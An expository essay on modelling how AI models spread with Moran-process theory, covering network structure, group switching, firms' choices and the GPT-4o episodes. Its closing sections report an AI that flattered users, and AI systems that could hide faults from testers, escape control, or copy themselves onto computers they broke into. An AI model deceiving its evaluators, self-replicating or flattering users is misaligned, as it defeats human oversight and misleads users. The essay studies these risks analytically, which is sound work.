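Choosing the best nodes from which to launch a model is hard even when the whole network is known. *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2024) studies a process in which fitness depends on the node as well as the type, as when a model suits one group of users better than another. For a fixed number of starting nodes, finding the set with the highest fixation probability is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In general, even telling whether the highest achievable probability is 0 or 1 is NP-hard.

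The problem is easier if the variant is at least as fit as the resident at every node. A developer can then add sites one at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the variant's chance of taking over, and reach at least 63% of the best possible chance. The developer still needs to know who influences whom and in which order replacements happen.

### Networks that help under both orders

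Until 2024, nobody knew of a network that amplified selection under both orders. Svoboda and colleagues compared several known amplifiers with eleven nodes each, and found that the star amplified selection only under birth-death updating, while the fan, a hub surrounded by linked pairs of nodes, did so only under death-birth updating. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (2019) proves that amplification under death-birth updating is bounded and disappears when the variant's advantage is large enough. For instance, large fans raise a slightly better variant's chance of taking over by up to half, but they lower that chance for any variant with $r$ above about 1.62.

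Svoboda and colleagues then built a network that amplifies selection under both update orders by joining a strong birth-death amplifier to a fan through one very weak link. Because the two parts rarely interact, a variant usually takes over or dies out in the part where it started before anything crosses the link. The link weights make most traffic between the parts flow out of the part that amplifies selection under the current order, which is the birth-death amplifier under birth-death updating and the fan under death-birth updating. A variant that takes over that part is therefore very likely to take over the other as well.

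The fan improves a slightly better variant's chance of taking over by a factor of at most about 1.5, so it must contain at least two-thirds of the nodes to make up for variants that start elsewhere. The other part then has at most a third of the nodes and must improve the chance at least threefold. A star only doubles it, so the design needs a stronger amplifier in that part.

In large enough populations, the network gives every variant with an advantage of up to 20% a higher fixation probability than it would have in an unstructured population. With 1,001 nodes, for example, a variant with a 5% advantage has a fixation probability of about 6.9% under birth-death updating and 5.4% under death-birth updating, compared with 4.8% in an unstructured population.

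These networks show that dependence on the order of events is avoidable, but they are weak evidence that existing hubs help better models spread. The networks need carefully chosen weights and rare contact between their parts, and Svoboda and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would find such a structure by chance.

### The cost in time

Even where a star raises the chance of fixation, it makes fixation much slower. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2018) show in *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* that under birth-death updating, a better variant needs on the order of $N \log N$ steps to take over an unstructured population and $N^2 \log N$ on a star. The star is slow because the variant gains a leaf only when the hub reproduces, and on the 101-node star the hub accounts for only about one birth in a hundred.

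If each user recommends a model once a month, a rough calculation shows that a model with a 10% advantage would spread from a tenth of users to nine-tenths in 46 months without a network, but would need about 190 years on a star with 101 nodes. The theory assumes that the model keeps this advantage throughout, which no AI model would do against competitors that release new versions every few months.

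Tkadlec and colleagues prove that no amplifier can be substantially faster than an unstructured population when both are large. They also calculated the chance and time of fixation for a variant with a 10% advantage on all 11,117 connected networks of eight nodes with two-way links. Fixation was fastest on the complete graph and most likely on the star.

One good compromise between the two replaces the single hub with a larger group of hubs, each linked to every outer node but not to one another. If the number of hubs grows with the population, but more slowly, fixation becomes as likely as on a star, with much less delay. A market in which many intermediate hubs each reach all users would therefore lose less time than one with a single hub.

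Whether an amplifier speeds up evolution depends on how often useful variants appear. For a population of 100 and variants with a 10% advantage, Tkadlec and colleagues find that the star gives the fastest evolution only if useful variants appear less than about once in 3,300 generations. If they appear more than once in ten generations, an unstructured population is faster than both the star and the compromise networks tested. If a generation lasts a month, these thresholds are about one useful variant every 280 years and one every ten months. AI developers release models often enough to be near or above the second rate, so a star would probably slow improvement. The calculation leaves out competition between useful variants that spread at the same time, which becomes common at such rates.

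### Hubs that hold many models

A model hub or router is a distribution channel and need not be a node that holds one type. Hugging Face offers millions of models at once, and a router can send consecutive requests to different models. A new model can therefore enter the hub without displacing another, whereas on a star graph it must first replace the model at the centre.

Stars amplify selection because a better variant benefits a second time when it reproduces from the hub. This second benefit disappears if the hub holds no model itself and passes each user's recommendation to another random user. The better model still gains from being recommended more often, but the process is then an ordinary Moran process among the users. In a large population, a 10% advantage then gives a fixation probability of 0.091, compared with 0.174 on a star.

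*Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations* (2020) covers graphs in which each node, including the hub, holds a mixed population of individuals, and migration between nodes is separate from birth and death. When migration is rare, a star can amplify or suppress selection, depending on the balance between migration into and out of the hub. If the two rates are equal, the star has no effect on the chance of fixation.

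More frequent migration makes stars less helpful. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (2023) simulated a star of five groups with about 1,000 individuals each. Depending on the balance of migration, starting in the hub could help or hinder a better variant, and starting on a leaf had the opposite effect. Averaged over starting places, the star always suppressed natural selection. These population models are closer to a hub that offers many AI models, but each group still has a limited size, while a repository can keep adding files.

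A hub with only one slot, such as the default assistant on a phone, does resemble the centre of a star, because its occupant must leave before another model can enter. But the results for star graphs also require that leaves fill the hub at random, with probability proportional to fitness, and a phone maker doesn't have to choose its default assistant that way.

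## What changes when one model serves many users at once?

In the Moran process, each step replaces one individual. When a company updates a model it hosts, all its users get the new version at about the same time. A version can therefore gain or lose millions of users in a single step.

Suppose 1,000 people use AI models, and a new model with $r = 1.1$ starts with 100 of them. If they switch one by one, Moran's formula gives the new model a 0.9999 chance of taking over. Now suppose ten companies each choose a model for 100 of these people, and all of a company's users switch together. This is a Moran process with ten individuals, the companies, and the new model starts with one of them. Its chance of taking over falls to 0.148.

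The new model is as good as before and starts with the same share of users. The table gives its chance for other group sizes.

| People who switch together | Number of groups | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.15 |

A model that was no better than the old one would have a 0.1 chance in every row, so large groups remove most of the benefit of being better. The number of users also stops affecting the chance. If one of the ten companies served half of all users, a new model that started there would still have a 0.148 chance, as long as each company counted equally in the process.

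### Simultaneous switching and shared choices

Users in a large group switch at the same time, and they also all switch to the same model. Only the second of these weakens selection. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, study a population in which each step removes a fraction $f$ of the individuals at random and fills each vacancy by a separate draw, weighted by fitness. Replacing one individual at a time gives the Moran process, and replacing everyone gives the Wright-Fisher model. In a large population, a single variant with a small advantage $s = r - 1$ takes over with probability

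$$\frac{2s}{2-f}.$$

A single mutant with a 1% advantage has a 1% chance of taking over the population in the Moran process, 1.3% if half the population is replaced at each step, and 2% if everyone is. Simultaneous replacement therefore makes selection more effective when the replacements are drawn independently. In the Moran process, luck affects both how long individuals last and how often they reproduce. If everyone is replaced at every step, all individuals last equally long, which removes the first source of chance.

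The users of a hosted model don't get independent draws, because one decision applies to all of them. Population geneticists treat this as a case of high offspring variance.

### Haldane's approximation

The offspring variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how unequal individuals are in the number of copies they leave. The fixation probability of a single variant with a small selective advantage $s$ in a large population is about $2s/\sigma^2$, according to a rule of thumb named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2022), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, trace the reasoning to papers by Ronald Fisher, Haldane and Sewall Wright between 1922 and 1931.

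The argument treats a rare variant's copies as independent of one another. Suppose the variant leaves $k$ copies, where $k$ is random with average $1+s$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $p$ for the chance that a single copy's line lasts. The variant's own line lasts if at least one of the $k$ lines does, so $p$ is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$. For small $p$ this is about $kp - \tfrac12 k(k-1)p^2$. When $s$ is small, the average of $k(k-1)$ is close to $\sigma^2$, so

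$$p \approx (1+s)\,p - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{2s}{\sigma^2}.$$

The $\sigma^2$ term corrects for overlap. Several surviving lines count as one success, so each extra copy from the same individual adds less to the variant's chance of survival. If a few individuals leave most of the copies, more of those copies are redundant, and the variant's chance is lower for the same average number of copies.

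The offspring variance is about 1 in the Wright-Fisher model and 2 in the Moran process, which gives a variant with a small advantage $s$ fixation probabilities of $2s$ and $s$. If each resident instead leaves 100 copies with a probability of 1% and otherwise none, the variance is about 100. A variant with a 10% advantage then leaves 100 copies with a probability of 1.1%, and its line has only a 0.2% chance of lasting, compared with 9% in the Moran process. The variant usually disappears at once, and even if it leaves 100 copies, its line lasts only 18% of the time.

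Drift is also stronger when users switch in groups. If $b$ users always switch together, the variance per user in the number of successors is $b$ times what it would be if they switched separately. Drift among $N$ users is then as strong as it would normally be among $N/b$. With groups of 100, for example, 1,000 users drift as much as ten who switch separately.

Model files also leave very unequal numbers of descendants, as in the Granite 3.1 family tree, where most of the first generation had none.

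### How far the approximation holds

Mathematicians have recently proved Haldane's formula for many Cannings models, with separate proofs for different strengths of selection. These models describe fixed-size populations where individuals of the same type all have the same chance of leaving any given number of copies. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2020) cover advantages well above $1/N$ but well below $1/\sqrt N$. The 2022 paper with the same main title covers advantages well above $1/\sqrt N$ that still shrink as the population grows. In a population of a million, the dividing line is an advantage of about 0.1%. Near that line, the formula is only a conjecture.

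These theorems apply in the limit of large populations and small advantages, so they don't establish how accurate the formula is for a particular market. In a large Moran population, the formula gives a variant with a 10% advantage a 0.1 probability of fixation, close to the exact value of 0.091.

The theorems in Boenkost and colleagues' 2022 paper also require that no individual's descendants make up too much of the next generation. A company that moves a third of all users to a new model breaks this condition.

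Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, model greater inequality by letting the chance that an individual leaves more than $n$ copies fall in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. Below $\alpha = 2$, very large families are common enough to make the variance infinite in an unlimited population, so Haldane's formula no longer applies. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, they find by simulation and an informal argument that the fixation probability is proportional to $s^{1/(\alpha-1)}$.

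Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2024), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population*, prove a precise version for a closely related model. As the population grows, the chance approaches

$$(\alpha s)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

provided that the advantage shrinks with population size but stays well above $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more inequality. The formula gives these chances for a variant with a 1% advantage in a large enough population:

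| $\alpha$ | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|
| 2 (Haldane's formula) | 2% |
| 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.02% |

A variant's quality still affects its chance of fixation in such populations. At $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling a small advantage quadruples that chance, compared with only a doubling under Haldane's formula. But the chance is so low to begin with that most better variants are lost.

Okada and Hallatschek also explain why a rare type usually declines in such a population even if it is as good as its rival. The individual that leaves the most copies is more likely to belong to the more common type. In their simulations of neutral variants that started at 1%, the average share stayed at 1% because a few variants made large gains, but the median share fell to zero. By the same logic, if a few large contracts decided where users went, a new AI model that is as good as an established one would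 lose users in most periods, so its losses would be weak evidence of lower quality.

Inequality is greatest when each reproduction event replaces a sizeable fraction of the population, however large the population is. Birkner and colleagues show that in such a model, even a better variant's chance of taking over a population of size $N$ is only of order $1/N$. Suppose each event replaces a random 10% of individuals with copies of one parent. A lone variant has a $1/N$ chance of being that parent and about a 10% chance of being replaced, so its probability of becoming a parent before it disappears is about $10/N$. This is 1% in a population of 1,000 and 0.001% in a population of a million. A moderately higher chance of being chosen as the parent would change these figures only slightly.

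### Why large events can also help better variants

Der, Epstein and Plotkin (2011), in *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift*, seem to contradict these results. They compare the Wright-Fisher model with models in which a neutral variant's share has the same average and variance from one generation to the next, but can occasionally jump by a large amount. In these models, a better variant's chance of fixation can be orders of magnitude higher than in the Wright-Fisher model, and in some of them the variant is certain to take over. In 2012, the same researchers reported a similar advantage for better variants in a model where one parent can fill a large share of the population. Der (2010), in *A Theory of Generalised Population Processes*, estimates that the chance of fixation for a single copy of a better variant can range from about $s$ to 1 in this class of models,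 so the Wright-Fisher value of $2s$ is near the bottom.

The two sets of results come from models that hold different things fixed. Okada and Hallatschek replace the whole population every generation, and Birkner and colleagues give each individual a constant risk of death. Under either assumption, more unequal family sizes add to the effect of chance. Der and colleagues keep the total variance fixed, so a model with large jumps must have little random change between them, and selection can work almost undisturbed during that time.

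The effect is clearest in one of Der's models. Every resident leaves exactly one copy in each generation until a random individual replaces the whole population, which happens after $N$ generations on average. The offspring variance is about 1, as in the Wright-Fisher model. If a variant with a 1% advantage starts with ten of 1,000 places, selection raises its share to half in about 460 generations, while the average wait for the replacement is 1,000 generations. The variant therefore often holds most of the places when the replacement comes, so the random individual is then likely to be a variant. Der's formula gives the variant a 64% chance of taking over, compared with 18% in the Wright-Fisher model. A neutral variant would have a 1% chance in both.

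The guarantee of fixation depends on a further idealisation, which is that shares are continuous. In one of the cases that Der analyses, the variant's share jumps about three times every $N$ generations, and a downward jump leaves it with a random fraction of its previous share. If the variant's advantage exceeds $3/N$, its growth between jumps outweighs these losses on average, and it always recovers. With continuous shares, a jump can never remove the variant completely, but in a real population the variant goes extinct if its share falls below one individual.

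For AI models, the effect of large events therefore depends on what users do between them. If people steadily move to better models and bulk switches are rare, a better model may already have most of the users when a bulk switch comes. In the example with ten companies, users switch only when their company does, so selection can't act between bulk switches. If the companies switched less often, the process would take longer, but the 0.148 would stay the same.

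### When one operator judges better than many users

The example also assumes that a company is no better at choosing between models than a single user is. But a company can collect evidence from all its users, which may raise the effective value of $r$.

With $r = 1.1$, the new model is 1.1 times as likely to win a user as to lose one, which is equivalent to a person comparing the two models and picking the better one 52.4% of the time. Suppose people often pick the worse model because their experience of each model reflects its quality with normally distributed errors. A company that averages the experience of 100 users reduces the typical error to a tenth and picks the better model 72.5% of the time. This raises the effective $r$ to 2.6 and the new model's chance of spreading from one company to all ten from 0.148 to 0.62.

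This is still well below the 0.9999 for users who switch one by one, because the new model starts with only one company and a single bad decision can eliminate it. Its chance would reach 0.99 if each company had evidence from about 1,500 users.

Large providers have far more users than this, but averaging removes only errors that differ from user to user. If the errors of the 100 users have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the effective $r$ is 1.3 instead of 2.6, and the chance of takeover is 0.27. More users would help little, because the shared part of the error would remain. For example, users might all overrate a model that flatters them. A company may also choose a model for reasons other than its users' experience, such as cost.

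### The replacement and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out a mass replacement on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the app's menu. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and the change did not depend on whether they preferred the new model. Many objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer style. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they, but not free users, could select it from the menu. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

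GPT-4o lost almost all its ChatGPT users within days because of one company's decision. Moran-process and evolutionary-graph models calculate fixation probabilities from many small replacements, so those probabilities don't apply to such an event.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so the model was extinct only if the population is defined as ChatGPT users. OpenAI also still had the model's weights, so it could have brought GPT-4o back even if no developers had been using it.

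### Extinction that can be reversed

A lost type cannot return in the Moran process, but an AI model with no users can return as long as someone keeps its file and has hardware that can run it.

Seeds that lie dormant in the soil are a partial biological parallel. Alexandre and colleagues note that these seeds can produce offspring many generations later. Seeds eventually die, though, while a model's file can stay unchanged indefinitely.

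If lost types can return, fixation is no longer permanent, and each type's long-run share of users is a more useful quantity. Der and Plotkin (2018) calculate this in *The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive skew* for two equally fit types, when individuals occasionally change type spontaneously. The long-run average share depends only on how often individuals change in each direction. If users of the old model spontaneously switch to the new one twice as often as users of the new model switch back, the new model's average share is two-thirds, even if one parent's offspring sometimes replace a large part of the population.

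When one type is better, group switching greatly changes how long each type stays in control. In the example with ten companies, suppose that a lost model occasionally returns at one company, equally often for both models, and either takes over or disappears before anything else happens. The better model takes over from one company with probability 0.148, and the worse one with probability 0.063. The better model therefore holds the market 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, leaving out periods when both are in use. If 1,000 users switched separately instead, the worse model would almost never regain the market.

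An operator can also bring a model back to many users at once, which avoids the early losses that eliminate most variants. If the worse model returned at three of the ten companies instead of one, its chance of taking over again would rise from 6% to 21%. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to all paying ChatGPT subscribers, so it did not have to spread from a single user.

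## What changes when firms decide which models spread?

The Moran process treats fitness as a property of the type, but a company can change how fast an AI model spreads without altering the model. Suppose a phone offers two equally good AI assistants, and 90% of buyers keep the maker's default. The default gains users nine times as fast as the other, so its relative fitness is 9. If the maker switches the default to the other assistant, the first one's relative fitness drops to 1/9 the same day.

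Prices, contracts and release decisions have similar effects, so in a market the relative fitness $r$ can differ between customers, change when a competitor reacts, and depend on how people choose.

### Fitness that differs between nodes

In *Environmental Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Maciejewski and Puleo (2018) give each node and each individual one of two colours. An individual has fitness $r$ on a node of its own colour and fitness 1 on a node of the other colour. For AI models, if each node is a customer, its colour could stand for a contract that makes one model cheaper for that customer. Two equally good models would then differ in fitness at every node, and the model favoured by the contract would have the advantage.

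If a fraction $d$ of the nodes favours the variant and the rest favour the resident, a variant on a random node has an average fitness of $dr+(1-d)$, and a resident has $(1-d)r+d$. For an unstructured population under birth-death updating, Maciejewski and Puleo find that Moran's formula still works approximately, with the ratio of these two averages in place of $r$:

$$\frac{dr+(1-d)}{(1-d)r+d}.$$

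The approximation agreed well with their simulations of 50 individuals. For $r = 1.1$ and a population of 100, it gives a variant that starts from one copy these chances:

| Share of nodes that favour the variant | Effective relative fitness | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.04% |
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 60% | 1.02 | 2.2% |
| 75% | 1.05 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 1.10 | 9.1% |

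A company that raised its share of contracts from 40% to 60% would make its model more than six times as likely to take over, without changing the model.

On a network, the arrangement of the nodes can matter more than their number. Maciejewski and Puleo prove that under birth-death updating, $r$ has no effect if every link joins two nodes of different colours. A star meets this condition if the resident has the advantage at the hub and the variant has it at every leaf. With 100 leaves, a variant that starts on a leaf has a 1% chance of taking over, the same as a neutral one, whether its advantage on the leaves is 10% or tenfold. If the variant had a 10% advantage at every node, the chance would be 17%.

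The reason is that a variant and a resident at opposite ends of a link are always equally fit, since either both are on nodes that suit them or neither is. A distributor with one slot that favours the old model could therefore cancel a new model's advantage among all its customers. The cancellation is exact only if the old model's advantage at the hub equals the new model's advantage on the leaves. The result does not generally hold under death-birth updating.

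A model may even have its best chance of spreading if it launches with a customer it doesn't suit. Maciejewski and Puleo describe two groups of three nodes, with very weak links between the groups. Two nodes in the first group favour the variant, but only one in the second does. When $r$ is large, the variant has a better chance if it starts on the first group's unfavourable node than on the second group's favourable one. In the first group, neither the variant nor its neighbours start on nodes that suit them, and the variant almost certainly takes over the group once it reaches a node that suits it. In the second, both neighbours start on nodes that suit them, so they reproduce as fast as the variant does.

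### Competitors who react

An established company can lower a newcomer's relative fitness by improving its own offer. Suppose users copy one another according to the Fermi rule, and their payoff is a model's benefit minus its price. A newcomer whose payoff is 0.1 higher then has a relative fitness of 1.11 at $\beta = 1$. The established company can bring this down to 1 by cutting its price by 0.1, and it can wait until the newcomer looks like a threat.

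The table gives a newcomer's chance of spreading from one user to all 100 if the company cuts its price whenever the newcomer has at least ten users.

| Response | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Price cut of 0.1, which makes the offers equal | 2.3% |
| Price cut of 0.2, which makes the old model the better offer | 0.003% |

These numbers come from the formula for a relative fitness $r_j$ that varies with the number of variants, $j$. That formula works here only because the company follows a fixed rule based on the newcomer's current number of users. If the company also reacts to rumours, to its own cash reserves or to how fast the newcomer has grown, the number of users is no longer enough to predict what happens next, and the model would have to track these other factors as well.

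Both price cuts also raise the question of what a newcomer's failure shows about its quality. A newcomer that fails after the larger cut has lost to a worse model at a lower price, so its failure shows little. The low price may also be temporary, since the company can raise it once the newcomer has gone.

### Copying others and checking one's own payoff

*The Cooperation Ceiling* works out the consequences of the Moran process having no decision step by comparing two kinds of rule for changing strategy. Under a purely "extrinsic" rule, such as the Moran process or the Fermi rule, people look at how well others are doing with each strategy. A person following the Fermi rule can refuse to copy, but the decision still depends on the other person's payoff, which may differ from what the copier would get.

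The paper studies two purely "intrinsic" rules, under which people consider only their own payoffs. In aspiration dynamics, people tend to switch if their payoff falls short of a target. In introspection dynamics, they pick an alternative at random, work out what their payoff would be if they switched and everyone else stayed the same, and tend to switch if it would be higher.

The rules can lead to different choices, as in this game with eight players. Each player decides whether to pay 1 into a pot, and the organiser multiplies the pot by ten and divides it equally among the players. Each payment returns 10/8, or 1.25, to every player, so paying always leaves a player 0.25 better off than not paying. But players who don't pay end up with more than those who do. If four players pay, everyone receives 5, which leaves the payers with 4 after their payment. A payer who copies a non-payer shrinks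 the pot and gets 3.75 instead of 4. Each player has 9 if everyone pays and nothing if nobody does.

The paper proves that, in such a game, the long-run average share of payers is at most one-half under any extrinsic rule with no built-in preference for one strategy, including the Moran process and the Fermi rule. The theorem assumes that each non-payer earns more than every payer in every mixed population. It also assumes that strategies occasionally change at random, with equal probability in either direction, because the process would otherwise stop once everyone had the same strategy.

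The proof starts from a neutral version in which all payoffs are equal. The two strategies are then interchangeable, so each has an average share of one-half. The real payoffs make every switch towards paying at most as likely as in the neutral version, and every switch away at least as likely. Any resulting shortfall in payers cannot reverse later, because in the neutral version, having more payers now never leads to fewer later.

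The researchers also calculated the long-run share of payers for populations of two to eight players under many combinations of contributions, multipliers and other settings. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which payers made up more than half the population.

| Rule | Paying costs the player more than it returns | Paying returns more than it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
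| Fermi rule | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

Simulations of up to 100 players gave the same pattern, although aspiration exceeded one-half by less as the population grew. Intrinsic rules let people recognise a choice that benefits them even when others benefit more, but they do not make anyone generous, as the first column shows.

An AI assistant that reports security flaws to everyone, at some disadvantage to its own user, acts as a cooperator. Users who copied whoever was doing best would tend to abandon it, even if each of them was better off with it overall. In other simulations where selfish assistants spread by imitation, the results may also depend on the copying rule as well as on the assistants. Introspection would change the outcome only if unselfish behaviour benefited the individual user.

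Introspection also changes how an ordinary improvement spreads. If a new model gives each user a payoff higher by $\Delta$, and users repeatedly compare it with the old one, each of them is using the new model a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

of the time in the long run, whatever the others do. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 52%, and with $\beta = 30$ it is 95%. A new model cannot die out through early bad luck, because people can try it without meeting anyone who uses it. The process also never ends, so there is no fixation probability to calculate.

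When a business tests several models on its own work before buying one, its choice resembles introspection dynamics more than the Moran process, because it compares its own payoffs. A company that picks a model for its customers also looks at its own payoff, but that may be revenue or user ratings, and neither necessarily matches what is good for the customers.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

An update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 shows how such a check can favour the wrong model. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed too readily, even when they were wrong.

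Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the positive A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) said the biggest miss was that OpenAI let these tests overrule its testers' impressions.

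The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they measured whether users liked the model, and users' approval had already shaped its training. The update's training included new reward signals based on user feedback, which Marketing AI Institute says may have overpowered existing safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the problem. The tests were therefore likely to repeat the error instead of exposing it.

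Users complained soon after the release. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

The update therefore has no single value of $r$. Users in the A/B tests seemed to prefer it, which suggests a value above 1. OpenAI then moved almost all of ChatGPT's users to it at once, and moved them off it a few days later. The evidence that OpenAI counted changed between those two decisions. To predict how such a model will spread, we need to know which evidence the company considers and how much weight it gives to each part.

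More testing doesn't help if the tests reward the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study this with a model in which each generation faces one of two environments, and only individuals that took the action suited to that environment reproduce. If the first environment occurs with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction $p$ of its members take the first action. If a fraction $f$ take it instead, the logarithm of the lineage's growth per generation falls short of the best possible, on average, by

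$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

Suppose $p = 0.6$ and half of the members take the first action at the start. The lineage then grows about 2% less per generation than it could. If an evaluator wrongly assumes that $p = 0.9$ and rewards members on that basis, the share taking the first action moves towards 90% ($f = 0.9$), where the lineage grows 27% less than it could. By the evaluator's measure, though, the shortfall falls from 31% to zero. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants per generation only speeds up the move towards the wrong target. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on actual growth, but this may take a long time.

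### Natural selection or domestication?

Researchers disagree about whether competition among AI models counts as natural selection, and about what follows if it does. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it counts, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit what made their parents successful. AI models differ, companies keep and copy some more than others, and new models inherit features from old ones.

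Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or will return the favour, and he expects neither condition to hold between humans and much more capable AI. He predicts that companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and hand over more and more decisions to them. The agents that spread will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. This can happen even if no company wants it, because each may fear losing to a less careful competitor.

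In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks's argument starts from a broad definition of selection that includes such breeding, but its conclusion relies on what happens when selection is blind.

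Their test for domestication is whether humans decide which individuals breed. An animal that escapes this control "goes feral". By this test, AI models are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making copies of itself in competition with other models. Domesticated models aren't necessarily safe, however. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

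Hendrycks expects selfish traits to have an $r$ above 1 because they help companies win, while Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to push it below 1. Moran's formula cannot settle this disagreement because $r$ is one of its inputs.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can favour safety. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge the limits of the comparison. AI has many more uses and ways to fail than a reactor, and its developers understand it less well. Competition for customers also protects only against faults that customers notice and dislike, and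 ChatGPT's users seemed to like the sycophantic model in the A/B tests.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that even very simple programs in ecosystem scenarios reliably evolve cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. One well-known example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

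The three researchers also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait made the organisms harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. A related press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous, citing the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

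Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. On this view, a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that a system can become more skilled and stay controllable, but a chess program's skill covers only chess. It is weak evidence about systems that write software and use the internet, because their skills could also help them avoid being shut down.

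Another objection in the *PNAS* paper is that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and a platform selecting models that keep people online or a criminal selecting models that evade filters can later undo a company's careful choices. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that their different aims make it less likely that all lineages will develop the same dangerous trait. A model that someone selects to be addictive resembles a cigarette, which is harmful because of what its makers want. Whether anyone intended the addictiveness matters more for deciding whom to regulate than for predicting what spreads, because an addictive model can have an $r$ above 1 either way.

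In July 2026 *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, with a reply from the three researchers. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype". Tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million requests, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of finding no failures. If 500 million people then send the model one request a week, it will fail about 500 times a week.

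Boudry responds further in *What Does AI Want?*, conceding that breeders of AI probably see only its behaviour and that this carries some risk. But the same was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Potato breeders, however, have often produced poisonous varieties by accident, as Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions. A potato breeder's mistake also stays local at first, while a hosted model can reach all its users at once.

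The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues expect AI systems that deceive people to gain influence over them, and perhaps to use that influence to copy themselves. Boudry denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. His reason holds for most single conversations but is less clear for testing before release. If one candidate hides a fault from its testers and another doesn't, the first is more likely to be released and to become the basis for later models. Boudry points out that companies retrain models when they discover deception, but this doesn't address deception they miss.

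### What would change if models copied themselves

Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human choice would be dangerous and would fit the biological model much better. Boudry and Friederich expect that such systems would become selfish if they competed for many generations. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues. The two sides disagree about how close such systems are. Boudry stresses that AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but they don't show a self-sustaining population in which differences pass from copy to copy over many generations.

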